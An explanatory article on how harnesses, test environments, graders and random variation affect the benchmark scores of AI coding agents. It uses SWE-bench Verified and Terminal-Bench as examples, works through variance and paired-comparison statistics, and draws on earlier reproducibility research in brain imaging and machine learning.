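# How test environments and harnesses shift the measured capabilities of AI agents

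## What goes into an AI agent's test score

An AI agent is a language model that can act through the software around it. This software gives the model a task, then repeatedly runs the commands the model writes and returns their output, until the task is finished or the run reaches a limit. Developers, customers and governments compare agents largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a check at the end. The result is usually a pass rate, the share of tasks solved, and it typically appears in a table next to the name of a model.

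The model is only one part of what produces an agent's test score. Anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating a model and a harness working together, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The harness, which many engineers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It builds the prompts, supplies the tools, manages how much of the past conversation the model can read, and decides when to stop. The agent works in an environment that includes an operating system, a processor, installed packages, limits on memory and time, and perhaps a network connection. A program called the grader then decides whether each attempt passed. The harness, the environment, the grader and the way the model is served make up the setup, which is everything behind a score except the model and the tasks.

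Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that coding benchmarks combine all of this into a single score, which readers then attribute to the model. When two models have run in different setups, the setups may account for part of the gap between their scores. Statisticians call this kind of misleading factor a confounder.

### The benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks, each taken from a problem report that the maintainers of one of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. OpenAI released it in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from the older SWE-bench and filtered out those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: many of the tasks that models still failed had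 tests that rejected correct solutions, and every frontier model OpenAI examined had seen at least some of the problems and answers in training. Frontier systems have since come close to solving every task. *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the independent testing company Vals AI, lists a top score of 97% as of 1 September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. Studies that use SWE-bench Verified are still good evidence of how an agent's setup affects its score, but they don't reliably show what the best current agents can do.

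SWE-Bench Pro is built in a similar way, but has longer tasks and covers more programming languages. Its public part has 731 tasks. OpenAI first recommended it as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Terminal-Bench, which Stanford and the Laude Institute began in 2025, covers command-line work more broadly, such as building a Linux kernel from source, training a model, or configuring a server. Version 2.0 has 89 handmade tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having a written instruction, an environment, a set of tests, and a reference solution, which is the benchmark's own known-correct answer (other sources call it the gold patch or the oracle). The version number matters because the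 number of tasks has changed across releases. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists five releases between May 2025 and August 2026, with 80, 89, 89, 74 and 66 tasks.

### The harnesses, and the software that runs the tests

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding harnesses and found that each had to address the same seven design areas: the main loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, sub-agents, and ways for users to add features. The solutions vary greatly in size.

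The research harness mini-SWE-agent, from Princeton and Stanford, is at the small end, with roughly 100 lines of code. It gives the model one tool, the bash command line, keeps the whole conversation in the model's context, and stops at a limit on cost or steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial harness, has 43 tools, can run several file searches at once and can start sub-agents. OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million lines of code, including its own isolation layer for three operating systems, and a memory that carries over between sessions. OpenCode and OpenHands are open-source and work with models from many developers. OpenCode has 17 tools and runs as a server that people connect to through separate programs. OpenHands writes every event to a permanent log and checks for five signs that an agent is stuck, such as repeating an action that keeps producing the same error.

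Most of the extra code in the commercial products serves purposes such as safety and user experience, so a large harness need not be better at solving problems. It may still suit one model better than another. Gorinova and colleagues note that a developer may have trained a model under particular conventions for using tools, which a harness can match well or badly. When a change of setup helps one model more than another, the setup and the model interact.

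A test also needs software to start the machines, launch the harness and collect the scores. Harbor, a Python library that began as the software for Terminal-Bench, now does this for many benchmarks. (Some sources call such software an "evaluation harness", which is different from the harness around a model.) According to Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, Harbor keeps the task, the harness and the rented or local machine separate, so that testers can combine them freely. One benefit is less work. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks in Harbor. Connecting 80 benchmarks to 22 agents pair by pair would take 1,760 pieces of software, while connecting each benchmark and each agent once to Harbor takes 102.

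Two tests can differ even when they use the same runner. The Terminal-Bench team's published command for running its benchmark specifies the benchmark version, a cloud provider, a harness, a model and the number of trials, where a trial is one attempt at one task. Every other setting comes from the task files or from defaults. For some harnesses, Harbor fetches the latest release if the tester names no version, so the same command can install a different version of the harness a month later. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, took more care than the command requires. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the hardware and resources behind its scores, and CAIS checked its setup by reproducing results that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 in Codex.

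### One task from start to score

Django is a widely used Python framework for building websites. One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns its login function, which queried the database even when the caller supplied no username. The reference solution adds one check that makes the function return immediately if the username or password is missing. An agent has to find the right place among Django's many files and write an equivalent fix.

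Two organisations that publish scores on this benchmark would test the agent quite differently. The table compares Vals AI's setup with the one that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, documents in *SWE-bench Verified*.

| | Epoch AI | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks counted | 484 | 500 |
| Harness | A simple loop of its own, unless stated otherwise | mini-SWE-agent, with a few results from other harnesses |
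| Tools in the standard harness | Bash, a text editor and a patch tool | Bash only |
| Limits on text | 2 million uncached and 20 million cached tokens per task | The highest output limit available, otherwise the provider's defaults |
| Environment | Bare Linux container without network access | One container per task, on isolated cloud machines |

A trial begins when a container starts from a container image. An image is a packaged file system that holds an operating system's files, a specific version of Python, the installed packages and, here, a copy of Django from before the fix. The container is a running, isolated instance of the image, in which an agent can change files and run programs without affecting the rest of the machine. Docker is the software usually used to make images and run containers. An image fixes much of the test environment, but not the hardware or the kernel (the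 core of the operating system), which the container shares with its host. Images are also built for a specific processor family, so a laboratory whose machines use another family needs a second build or an emulator, which translates each instruction and slows everything down.

The host also sets how much memory, disk space and processor time the container gets. A Harbor task file can specify these amounts, but doing so is optional, and according to Harbor's *Managing Resources*, any omitted value takes the cloud provider's default. Two laboratories with identical task files but different cloud providers can therefore run Django's test suite on machines of different sizes.

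Test designers also choose how much network access to allow. Harbor's *Network Policy* lists three options (open, closed, or open only to listed sites), which a task can set separately for the agent and the grader. Epoch AI closes the network and deletes the later history of the project's code, since either could lead the agent to the human fix. In version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team left the internet open and instructed agents not to look for solutions there. An open network lets agents use the tools they would have in real work, but it also exposes the test to outside changes. The Terminal-Bench (2026) notes on version 2.1 describe tasks whose images were fixed but which relied on outside packages and services that had since changed. This dependency drift can break a task or alter its difficulty even if no one edits the benchmark.

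Next the harness sends the prompt and the tool definitions, which describe what each tool does and how to call it. Epoch AI's prompt contains the problem report, the location of the code, the available tools and the budget in tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write). It also includes an instruction not to change the tests. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function and fail because the project's original tests still use the old name. Tool definitions can differ even between models in one evaluator's results table. Epoch AI, for example, gives newer OpenAI models OpenAI's own versions of the shell and patch tools.

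The model then issues a command, perhaps a search for the word "authenticate". The model runs on a remote server, which may belong to its developer or, if its weights are downloadable, to one of several hosting companies whose numerical precision and limits may differ. Many providers let the caller choose how much computation the model uses for reasoning, and this setting can change the answer while the model's name stays the same. A cap on output can cut off a reply before it is complete. If the server returns an error, some harnesses retry and others end the trial, in which case the evaluator must decide whether to repeat it or count it as a failure.

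The environment returns a list of matching files, and the harness adds it to the conversation. A long conversation eventually exceeds what the model can read at once. Terminus 2, Harbor's reference harness, by default shortens the conversation when fewer than 8,000 tokens of space remain. It first has the model summarise the work so far. In a second call, the model receives only the summary and writes questions about what is missing. In a third, it answers those questions from the full record. The harness then replaces the middle of the conversation with the summary and answers. Because mini-SWE-agent never trims its history, the same model would receive different text on the same long task under the two harnesses.

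The agent repeats a loop of reading the function, editing it and running some tests of its own until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a limit. Epoch AI checks its token limits after each turn and, when a run exceeds one, takes the code in its current state. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench allows eight hours for every task. Errors in counting tokens can affect only some models. Epoch AI found that its software had been miscounting the reasoning tokens of Google's models and fixed the error, which it did not expect to affect existing scores.

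Finally, the grader runs tests that the model has not seen. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two groups of tests. Those in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it. Those in the second passed both before and after, and they catch damage to the rest of the code. A single failure in either group fails the task. Test results can also depend on the environment. OpenAI noticed that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version, so a correct repair to the login function could be marked as a failure.

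Evaluators respond by dropping or fixing tasks, which creates further differences. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. The Terminal-Bench team now uses version numbers to show how a fix affects old results. A change in the first digit means the agent's side of the test has changed and trials need to be rerun. A change in the second means only the grader has changed, so saved work needs to be regraded. A change in the third means old scores are still valid.

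### Why small differences can grow

A question-and-answer test needs almost none of the software and tools that an agent test does. The tester sends a question, the model replies, and a short program compares the reply with the correct answer. The wording, sampling settings and marking still affect the score, but the computer between the tester and the model only passes text along, so the model picks the same option whether that computer has two gigabytes of memory or sixty-four.

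An agent works on that computer, and each step builds on the results of the one before, so mistakes can, as Anthropic puts it, "propagate and compound". Suppose the Django container has slightly too little memory and the operating system kills the agent's test run halfway. The agent may blame its own edit, which was correct, and start rewriting it. The extra attempts lengthen the conversation, the harness summarises it, and the summary omits the file that mattered. By then the trial is close to its time limit. With slightly more memory, the same model would have finished many steps earlier.

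The more steps a task takes, the more likely it is that some quirk of the setup ruins the attempt. If each step independently has a chance *q* of such an accident, the chance of at least one over *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at one in a thousand, that is 0.1% for a single exchange, about 5% for 50 steps and about 39% for 500. Some trials on recent versions of Terminal-Bench take several hundred steps. The formula overstates the risk for agents that notice an error and recover, as good ones often do. Real accidents also aren't independent, because they cluster in particular tasks, such as those that need a lot of memory.

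Output caps and time limits affect some models more than others. A model that writes at length reaches them sooner than a terse one, even if both would get the right answer with higher limits. The Terminal-Bench team found that under version 4.0's eight-hour limit, frontier models rarely or never ran out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5, which used far more tokens than Claude Opus 5, sometimes did.

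## How to separate the model's effect from the setup's effect and from chance

A setup can raise or lower scores and still allow a fair comparison between models. If two laboratories each test one model on machines with different amounts of memory, memory is a confounder, because it affects the scores and differs between the models. If one laboratory tests both models with two gigabytes, memory is a condition on the result. The comparison is fair, but it may not hold on machines with more memory. Memory is noise if the amount available in each trial depends on how busy the host is, whichever model is running. Noise makes scores less precise without favouring either model on average.

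More trials reduce noise but don't remove confounding. If each model runs on a different type of machine, even a thousand trials can't separate the model's effect from the machine's. Scheduling can also turn noise into a confounder. If an evaluator runs all of one model's trials on a busy weekday and all of the other's on a quiet Sunday, the models have in effect run on different machines. Alternating between the models, or assigning trials to machines at random, prevents this.

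Matching the setups removes confounding but not an interaction between setup and model, because the interaction is a real difference in how the models respond to the setup. Epidemiologists make the same distinction. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives the example of an exposure that triples the rate of a disease in men but raises it by only half in women, and calls this kind of effect "entirely different from confounding".

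### A worked example

The scores below are invented, though the memory experiments in a later section inspired them.

| | Tight memory | Loose memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 66 | 63 |
| Model B | 62 | 63 | 62.5 |
| Average | 61 | 64.5 | 62.75 |

If A's developer reports its score under loose memory and B's developer reports its score under tight memory, A leads by 4 points. When both models have tight memory, B leads by 2, and when both have loose memory, A leads by 3. The published scores therefore show the wrong model ahead for anyone with small machines and overstate A's lead by a point for anyone with big ones. No single correction would fix the comparison, because the extra memory adds 6 points to A's score and only 1 to B's.

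Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the score of model *M* in harness *H* as *B*(*M*, *H*) and split its variance into three parts:

Var(*B*) = Var<sub>M</sub>(E<sub>H</sub>[*B*]) + Var<sub>H</sub>(E<sub>M</sub>[*B*]) + interaction

The model effect is the variance of the models' average scores, each taken over all the harnesses. The harness effect is the variance of the harnesses' average scores, each taken over all the models. The interaction is the rest of the total variance. The same arithmetic works for memory or any other part of the setup. In the example, the variance of the four scores is 4.6875. The model averages, 63 and 62.5, have a variance of 0.0625, and the environment averages, 61 and 64.5, have a variance of 3.0625. That leaves 1.5625 for the interaction, a third of the total.

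The split between the model's effect and the harness's effect is exact only if the choices of model and harness are independent, as in a full grid where every model is run in every harness equally often. Leaderboards usually don't meet this condition, because developers tend to enter their own models in their own harnesses. A model's average score then includes the effect of its developer's harness.

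Zhang and colleagues also propose a second pair of measures, which are easily mistaken for the model and harness effects. The first is the variance across harnesses for each model, averaged over the models. In the example, this variance is 9 for A and 0.25 for B, so the average is 4.625. The second is the variance across models within each harness, averaged over the harnesses. Here the variances are 1 and 2.25, so the average is 1.625. Each average equals the corresponding effect plus the whole interaction term (3.0625 + 1.5625 for harnesses and 0.0625 + 1.5625 for models). The paper uses the same abbreviations for both pairs of measures, although the results can differ greatly. In the example, the harness variance is 49 times the model variance by the three-part split, but less than 3 times by the averages.

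### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Zhang and colleagues argue that when frontier models of comparable ability work on long tasks, the harness often accounts for at least as much of the variance in results as the model does. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. Long tasks here are those that need many steps of tool use, error recovery and context management. The thesis doesn't cover short tasks or comparisons in which one model is far ahead of the others.

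The paper's argument comes from control theory. A model in an agent receives only the information the harness passes to it, including whether a command failed. The paper identifies three factors that determine whether a long run succeeds: whether the agent keeps getting closer to the goal, how fast relevant information drops out of the context, and how many steps pass before the harness reports an error to the model. It treats all three as properties of the harness that a better model can't change.

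Recovery from errors depends on both the model and the harness. Even in a harness as small as mini-SWE-agent, a model with access to a command line can reread a file that has left its context, keep notes on disk, and run tests before it finishes. A better model may do more of this unprompted, so the same addition to a harness could help one model a great deal and another hardly at all.

Zhang and colleagues say their thesis would be refuted if a grid experiment on long tasks, with comparable models, showed a higher averaged model variance than averaged harness variance. Both averages contain the same interaction term, so this test only compares the model effect with the harness effect. Elsewhere they make a weaker claim, that the harness effect and the interaction together exceed the model effect. Suppose a grid gave 3 for the model, 2 for the harness and 2 for the interaction. The thesis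 would fail the proposed test, with 5 for the model average against 4 for the harness average, but the weaker claim would hold because the harness effect and the interaction total 4, against 3 for the model effect.

A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on which models and harnesses are included in the grid. The thesis covers only comparable models, which keeps model variance small by selection. Harnesses are not restricted in the same way, so including a very bad one can raise harness variance. The paper concedes that researchers have no agreed measure of how different two harnesses are, and that the usual evidence for calling models comparable, nearby positions on a leaderboard, itself depends on harnesses. Its own grid experiment, which is assessed alongside other tests in a later section, supports the thesis.

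### One locked harness, or a grid

An evaluator can compare models fairly in two ways. One is to run every model in the same harness, with the same environment, limits and grader. The other is to run every model in each of several harnesses and report the results for every combination.

Locking the harness takes less work and gives a clear ranking, but that ranking holds only for the harness used. In the memory example, an evaluator who locked memory at the tight setting would rank B first, while one who locked it at the loose setting would rank A first. Even when every model runs in the same locked harness, that harness may suit one model's training better than another's.

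Running every model in every harness can reveal such reversals. Zhang and colleagues require at least two models and two harnesses, with the task order, execution environment, grader, model settings and stopping rules held constant. They recommend reporting how much each model varies across harnesses, how much the models vary within each harness, and how many pairs of models swap ranks between harnesses. The number of runs grows quickly, since four models in three harnesses take twelve runs even without repeated trials. Two harnesses are enough to reveal an interaction, but they give little evidence of how large harness effects are in general.

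Many published comparisons pair each model with its developer's preferred harness. That is a sensible way to choose a product, since the customer will use the model and harness together, but it doesn't support a claim about the models alone. According to *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026), an evaluator making such a claim needs to test each model in several harnesses and each harness with several models.

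### How much the score changes when nothing else does

A difference between two cells of a grid means little unless we know how much scores vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, which control how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. They ran all 500 tasks ten times for each of the twelve combinations, producing 60,000 trajectories (complete records of trials).

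For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs (their typical distance from the average) ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. An evaluator who ran one of these agents once could have reported any score in its range, so an improvement of 2 or 3 points from a single run may be luck.

Scores still varied between runs at temperature 0, with standard deviations above 1.5 points in several combinations. In principle, the model always picks its most likely token at that setting, so every run should be identical. But rounding errors depend on the order of operations, which changes with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. Occasionally these errors change which token ranks as most likely.

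A single different token can change the rest of an agent's run. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django splits long lists into pages. Two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, one planned to "search" for the relevant code and the other to "check" it. The first run guessed a file path, looked only in that file and later inserted its patch in the wrong place, which broke the syntax. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

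Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores can also weaken the agent being measured. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, scored 31.4% on average in one harness at its recommended temperature of 1.0, and 20.4% at 0.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, at the median standard deviation, an evaluator needs about 9 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points, and 36 runs for a gain of 1 point. A single run of each is enough to detect a gain of 10 points. The models in this experiment solved about a sixth to two-thirds of the tasks, and neither harness shortened the conversation, so the figures may differ for stronger models or for harnesses that summarise it.

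Their data also compare models across harnesses, with enough repeated runs to separate the harness's effect from chance. At the recommended temperatures, Mistral's Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent, a minimal harness that the researchers wrote, and DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4%. In R2E-Gym, the harness that DeepSWE-preview's developers used to train it, the averages were 34.9% and 34.4%. Devstral-2's lead shrank from 32 points to half a point. With ten runs each, chance can't explain that change, but it could easily explain the remaining half-point lead.

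### Why more trials do not replace more tasks

Reruns show how much a score varies on one set of tasks. They can't show how much it depends on which tasks the designers happened to write. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats a benchmark's tasks as a sample from a much larger set of similar tasks. The standard error estimates how far the score typically lies from the pass rate on that larger set. For one run with pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, it is

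√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At a pass rate of 65% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 89), or about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval is about two standard errors either way, so the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 75%.

Two sources of error contribute to those 5 points: the tasks differ in difficulty, and the agent may pass a given task on one trial and fail it on the next. Miller separates them. With *K* trials per task, the variance of the average score is

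(*V*<sub>task</sub> + *V*<sub>trial</sub> / *K*) / *n*

where *V*<sub>task</sub> is the variance in the agent's chance of success from task to task, and *V*<sub>trial</sub> is the average variance between trials of the same task. More trials shrink only the second term. With unlimited trials, an evaluator would know exactly how often the agent solves each of the 89 tasks, but would know nothing about a ninetieth.

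How much error remains after repeated trials depends on how difficulty is spread over the tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared results from many benchmarks and found that the Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution describes this spread well. Under that distribution, *V*<sub>task</sub> and *V*<sub>trial</sub> are equal. For an agent that scores 65% on 89 tasks, the standard error then falls from 5.1 points with one trial per task to 3.9 with five, and more trials cannot bring it below 3.6. Running four times as many tasks once each would cut it to 2.5. The floor is higher for an agent that solves most tasks either always or never, because extra trials then add almost no information.

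The formula also assumes the tasks are independent. Tasks that share a source often aren't, since an agent that solves one may solve all of them. Miller found that allowing for this dependence tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage. Tasks from the same software project could cause a similar problem on coding benchmarks.

Published error bars often leave out the choice of tasks. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 in Codex at 83.4% ± 2.2 points and Claude 5 Fable in Claude Code at 83.1% ± 2.0 points. With Wang's distribution, 89 tasks and the standard command's five trials per task, variation between trials alone would give a 95% interval of about ±2.4 points, close to the published figures. Including variation from the choice of tasks would widen it to about ±6 points. Wang makes the same criticism of the intervals in the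 original Terminal-Bench paper.

The narrow interval is appropriate for a claim about these 89 tasks, but a claim about skill at command-line work needs the wide one. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the first without differing clearly on the second.

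### Comparing models task by task

Comparisons between models can be more precise than the scores themselves, provided that both models attempt the same tasks. If the tasks happen to be hard, both scores fall, and much of the error cancels in the difference. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task and calculating the standard error of those differences. In symbols,

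Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

The covariance term is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same tasks. An unpaired comparison omits this term, so in that case it overstates the standard error of the difference between their scores.

Suppose models A and B attempt 89 tasks once each. Both solve 50, A alone solves 12, B alone solves 8, and neither solves the other 19. A leads 62 to 58, a gap of 4.5 points. The unpaired standard error of that gap is 7.0 points. The paired standard error is 5.0 points, because the 69 tasks on which the models agree don't help distinguish them. The gap is still smaller than its standard error, so these results can't show which model is better. Wang found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. As a quick rule for reading tables, then, a gap on 89 tasks with one trial each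 needs to be about 10 points to stand out from chance.

Repeated trials help much more in a paired comparison of models than they do with a single score. Pairing removes the effect of question difficulty that the models share, and according to Wang, most of the remaining error usually comes from variation between trials. On HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, the smallest significant difference was 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging over many answers.

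The gain is smaller when models have different strengths, because the tasks don't affect them in the same way. *OpenGameEval* (2026) tested 13 models on 84 programming tasks in a game engine, with 16 trials of every task. Even with this repetition and a paired analysis, a typical pair of models had to differ by at least 9.2 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Pairing also doesn't remove confounding. If one model ran in Codex and the other in Claude Code, the task-by-task differences include the effect of the harness, just as the totals do.

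### What leaderboard ranks can support

Adjacent entries on a leaderboard usually differ by much less than 9 or 10 points. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) applied paired tests to the individual trials behind 61 Terminal-Bench 2.0 entries and found no significant difference in any of the 45 pairs among the ten best agents. It corrected for the number of comparisons, because 45 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false alarms even if all ten agents were equal.

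Among 26 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 24 of the 25 gaps between adjacent ranks were too small to distinguish from chance after resampling the tasks and correcting for multiple comparisons. About three-quarters of all 325 pairs did differ significantly, so the leaderboard is still informative about agents that are far apart.

A larger benchmark helps only if the agents' scores are far enough apart. Dong and colleagues estimate that, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, their statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points. In September 2024, the top ten agents spanned 19.2 points and fell into three distinguishable groups. By September 2026, the top ten spanned 3.6 points, and no pair differed significantly. Huang tested 45 top-ten pairs on the same benchmark and found five significant gaps when he treated each pair separately, but none after he corrected for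 making 45 comparisons. These results show that the benchmark can't put the agents in order, but the agents may still differ in ability.

Even a significant gap between two agents may come from their harnesses. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how well current benchmarks rank the models themselves. They used generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing that divides the variation in scores into signal and several kinds of noise. Reliability is the signal's share of the total, from 0 to 1. For a ranking of models based on *n*<sub>t</sub> tasks and *n*<sub>h</sub> harnesses, it is

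σ²<sub>model</sub> / (σ²<sub>model</sub> + σ²<sub>model×task</sub>/*n*<sub>t</sub> + σ²<sub>model×harness</sub>/*n*<sub>h</sub> + σ²<sub>rest</sub>/(*n*<sub>t</sub>*n*<sub>h</sub>))

The formula leaves out any harness effect that is the same for every model, because such an effect doesn't change the ranking. It includes the interaction between model and harness, which adds error that only averaging over more harnesses can reduce. Even with unlimited tasks, reliability can't exceed σ²<sub>model</sub> / (σ²<sub>model</sub> + σ²<sub>model×harness</sub>/*n*<sub>h</sub>). If the variances in the memory example held for a large population of models and environments, a ranking from a single environment would have a reliability of at most about 0.04, however many tasks it used.

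Most of the data, nearly 30,000 trials with 54 models and 13 harnesses, came from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. Hardy and colleagues count the same model at two reasoning settings as two models. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete agents, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of models. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks did more, raising the projected reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75.

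These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses and many model-harness combinations were missing. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two harnesses would agree on the order of the models. The estimate was 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval from nearly 0 to 0.58) and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers (95% interval from 0.63 to 0.95). The benchmarks seem to differ in how much the harness matters, but two or three harnesses are too few to tell by how much.

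Testing every combination of model, harness and benchmark doesn't help much if there are few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to safety scores from all 80 combinations of five models, four harnesses and four benchmarks. It estimated reliability at 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval reflects how much the estimate changes with the choice of models, so repeating the trials wouldn't narrow it much.

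## What earlier research on software and machine-learning reproducibility found

Researchers in other fields measured how computing environments affect results well before anyone tested AI agents. They usually ran the same program on the same input and changed one part of the computer or its software. One of the clearest examples comes from brain imaging.

### The same brain scans on different computers

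The program FreeSurfer estimates the volume of brain structures and the thickness of the cortex from an MRI scan. In 2012, fully analysing one brain could take 20 to 30 hours, so laboratories often divided the work among several machines. In *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version*, Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues (2012) checked whether doing so affected the results. They analysed 30 scans with three versions of FreeSurfer, on Macintosh and Hewlett-Packard workstations, and under two versions of the Macintosh operating system.

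Estimated volumes of brain structures differed by 8.8% on average between FreeSurfer 5.0.0 and two earlier versions, and by 64% for one small structure. Changing the workstation or the operating system had about half as large an effect. Repeated runs on the same workstation with the same software gave identical results, even with eight analyses running at once, so the differences between setups were not due to chance. They were similar in size to the differences that researchers look for in neurodegenerative disease.

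A laboratory that upgraded FreeSurfer between analysing its patients and its healthy volunteers could therefore mistake the effect of the upgrade for an effect of disease. Version 5.0.0 significantly shifted the average volume of about half the structures. Switching workstations was less risky because the resulting differences went in both directions and did not significantly shift any average volume.

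The workstation comparison wasn't a clean test of hardware, because the Macintosh machines used a 32-bit build of FreeSurfer and the Hewlett-Packard machine a 64-bit build. In *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems*, Glatard, Lewis and colleagues (2015) isolated the effect of the operating system better by running the same build of another imaging package, FSL, on two clusters with Intel processors. The clusters' Linux systems had mathematics libraries from 2006 and 2013. When FSL outlined 15 deep structures in each of 150 brains, only 12.7% of the outlines were identical on both clusters. Most of the others overlapped almost completely, but the lowest overlap score was 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement.

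Glatard and colleagues then recorded the program's calls to the mathematics library for one brain. The first 43 million calls gave the same results on both clusters. After that, the cosine function returned some values that differed by a single bit. Within another million calls, the two copies of the program were calling different functions, probably because rounded numbers determined how many times certain loops ran. Simple analyses, such as separating the brain from the rest of the head, gave identical or nearly identical results on both clusters.

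Agents also run long chains of operations, so a small early difference can grow in the same way. Containers remove one cause of such differences, because a container image includes its own copy of the mathematics library.

### Training the same model twice

Machine-learning researchers found similar problems in training, the process that produces a model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) studied algorithms that learn by trial and error to control simulated robots. They trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times with the same settings, changing only the random seed (the number that starts the random number generator). When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves differed significantly. This was only one of 126 possible ways to split the runs, so it shows that a false difference can arise but not how often. The result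 was still worrying because every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018).

Results also depended on the codebase. On one simulated task, three codebases for TRPO reached average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205 with the same nominal settings. Giving two algorithms the same settings didn't guarantee a fair comparison either. On another task, a larger neural network raised TRPO's reward slightly, from 2,828 to 2,909, but cut the reward of a related algorithm, PPO, from 2,790 to 61.

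In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues trained image classifiers 16 times each with identical data and settings. Even excluding runs that failed to learn, the best and worst runs of the same network differed by up to 10.8 points in accuracy. The researchers then fixed every random seed and kept the hardware and software the same, but one network's overall accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, and its accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. The 2.9-point range in overall accuracy was larger than the 0.8-point improvement another paper had reported over the same network.

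Pham and colleagues identified three causes of the remaining variation. Parallel processes could deliver the training data in a different order each time. The software also timed several methods for each calculation and kept the fastest, which wasn't always the same one. The threads of the graphics processor (GPU) could add numbers in different orders, which changed the rounding. Of 901 researchers and practitioners who answered a survey, 84% didn't know that such variation existed or weren't sure whether it did.

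Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared sources of variation by changing one at a time, with 200 training runs for each. Across five test cases, the choice of data caused the most variance. A model's random starting weights, which researchers often varied to check their results, generally caused less than half as much. The total variation was about as large as a typical published improvement.

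They advised varying as many of these sources as possible between runs, because averaging repeated runs can't remove the effect of a choice they all share, such as the tasks or harness used in every agent trial. Suppose a fixed choice accounts for a fifth of the variance. The average of ten runs that share it has 28% of the variance of a single run, and even unlimited runs can't reduce that below 20%. If the choice is made afresh for each of the ten runs, the figure is 10%.

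Later studies confirmed that the environment affects training. In *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023) ran three experiments five times each on every combination of 13 hardware and four software environments. The environment alone caused accuracy on the same examples to vary by more than 6%. In *Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software* (2025), retraining a model with the same pipeline, seed and GPU hardware still produced a different structure.

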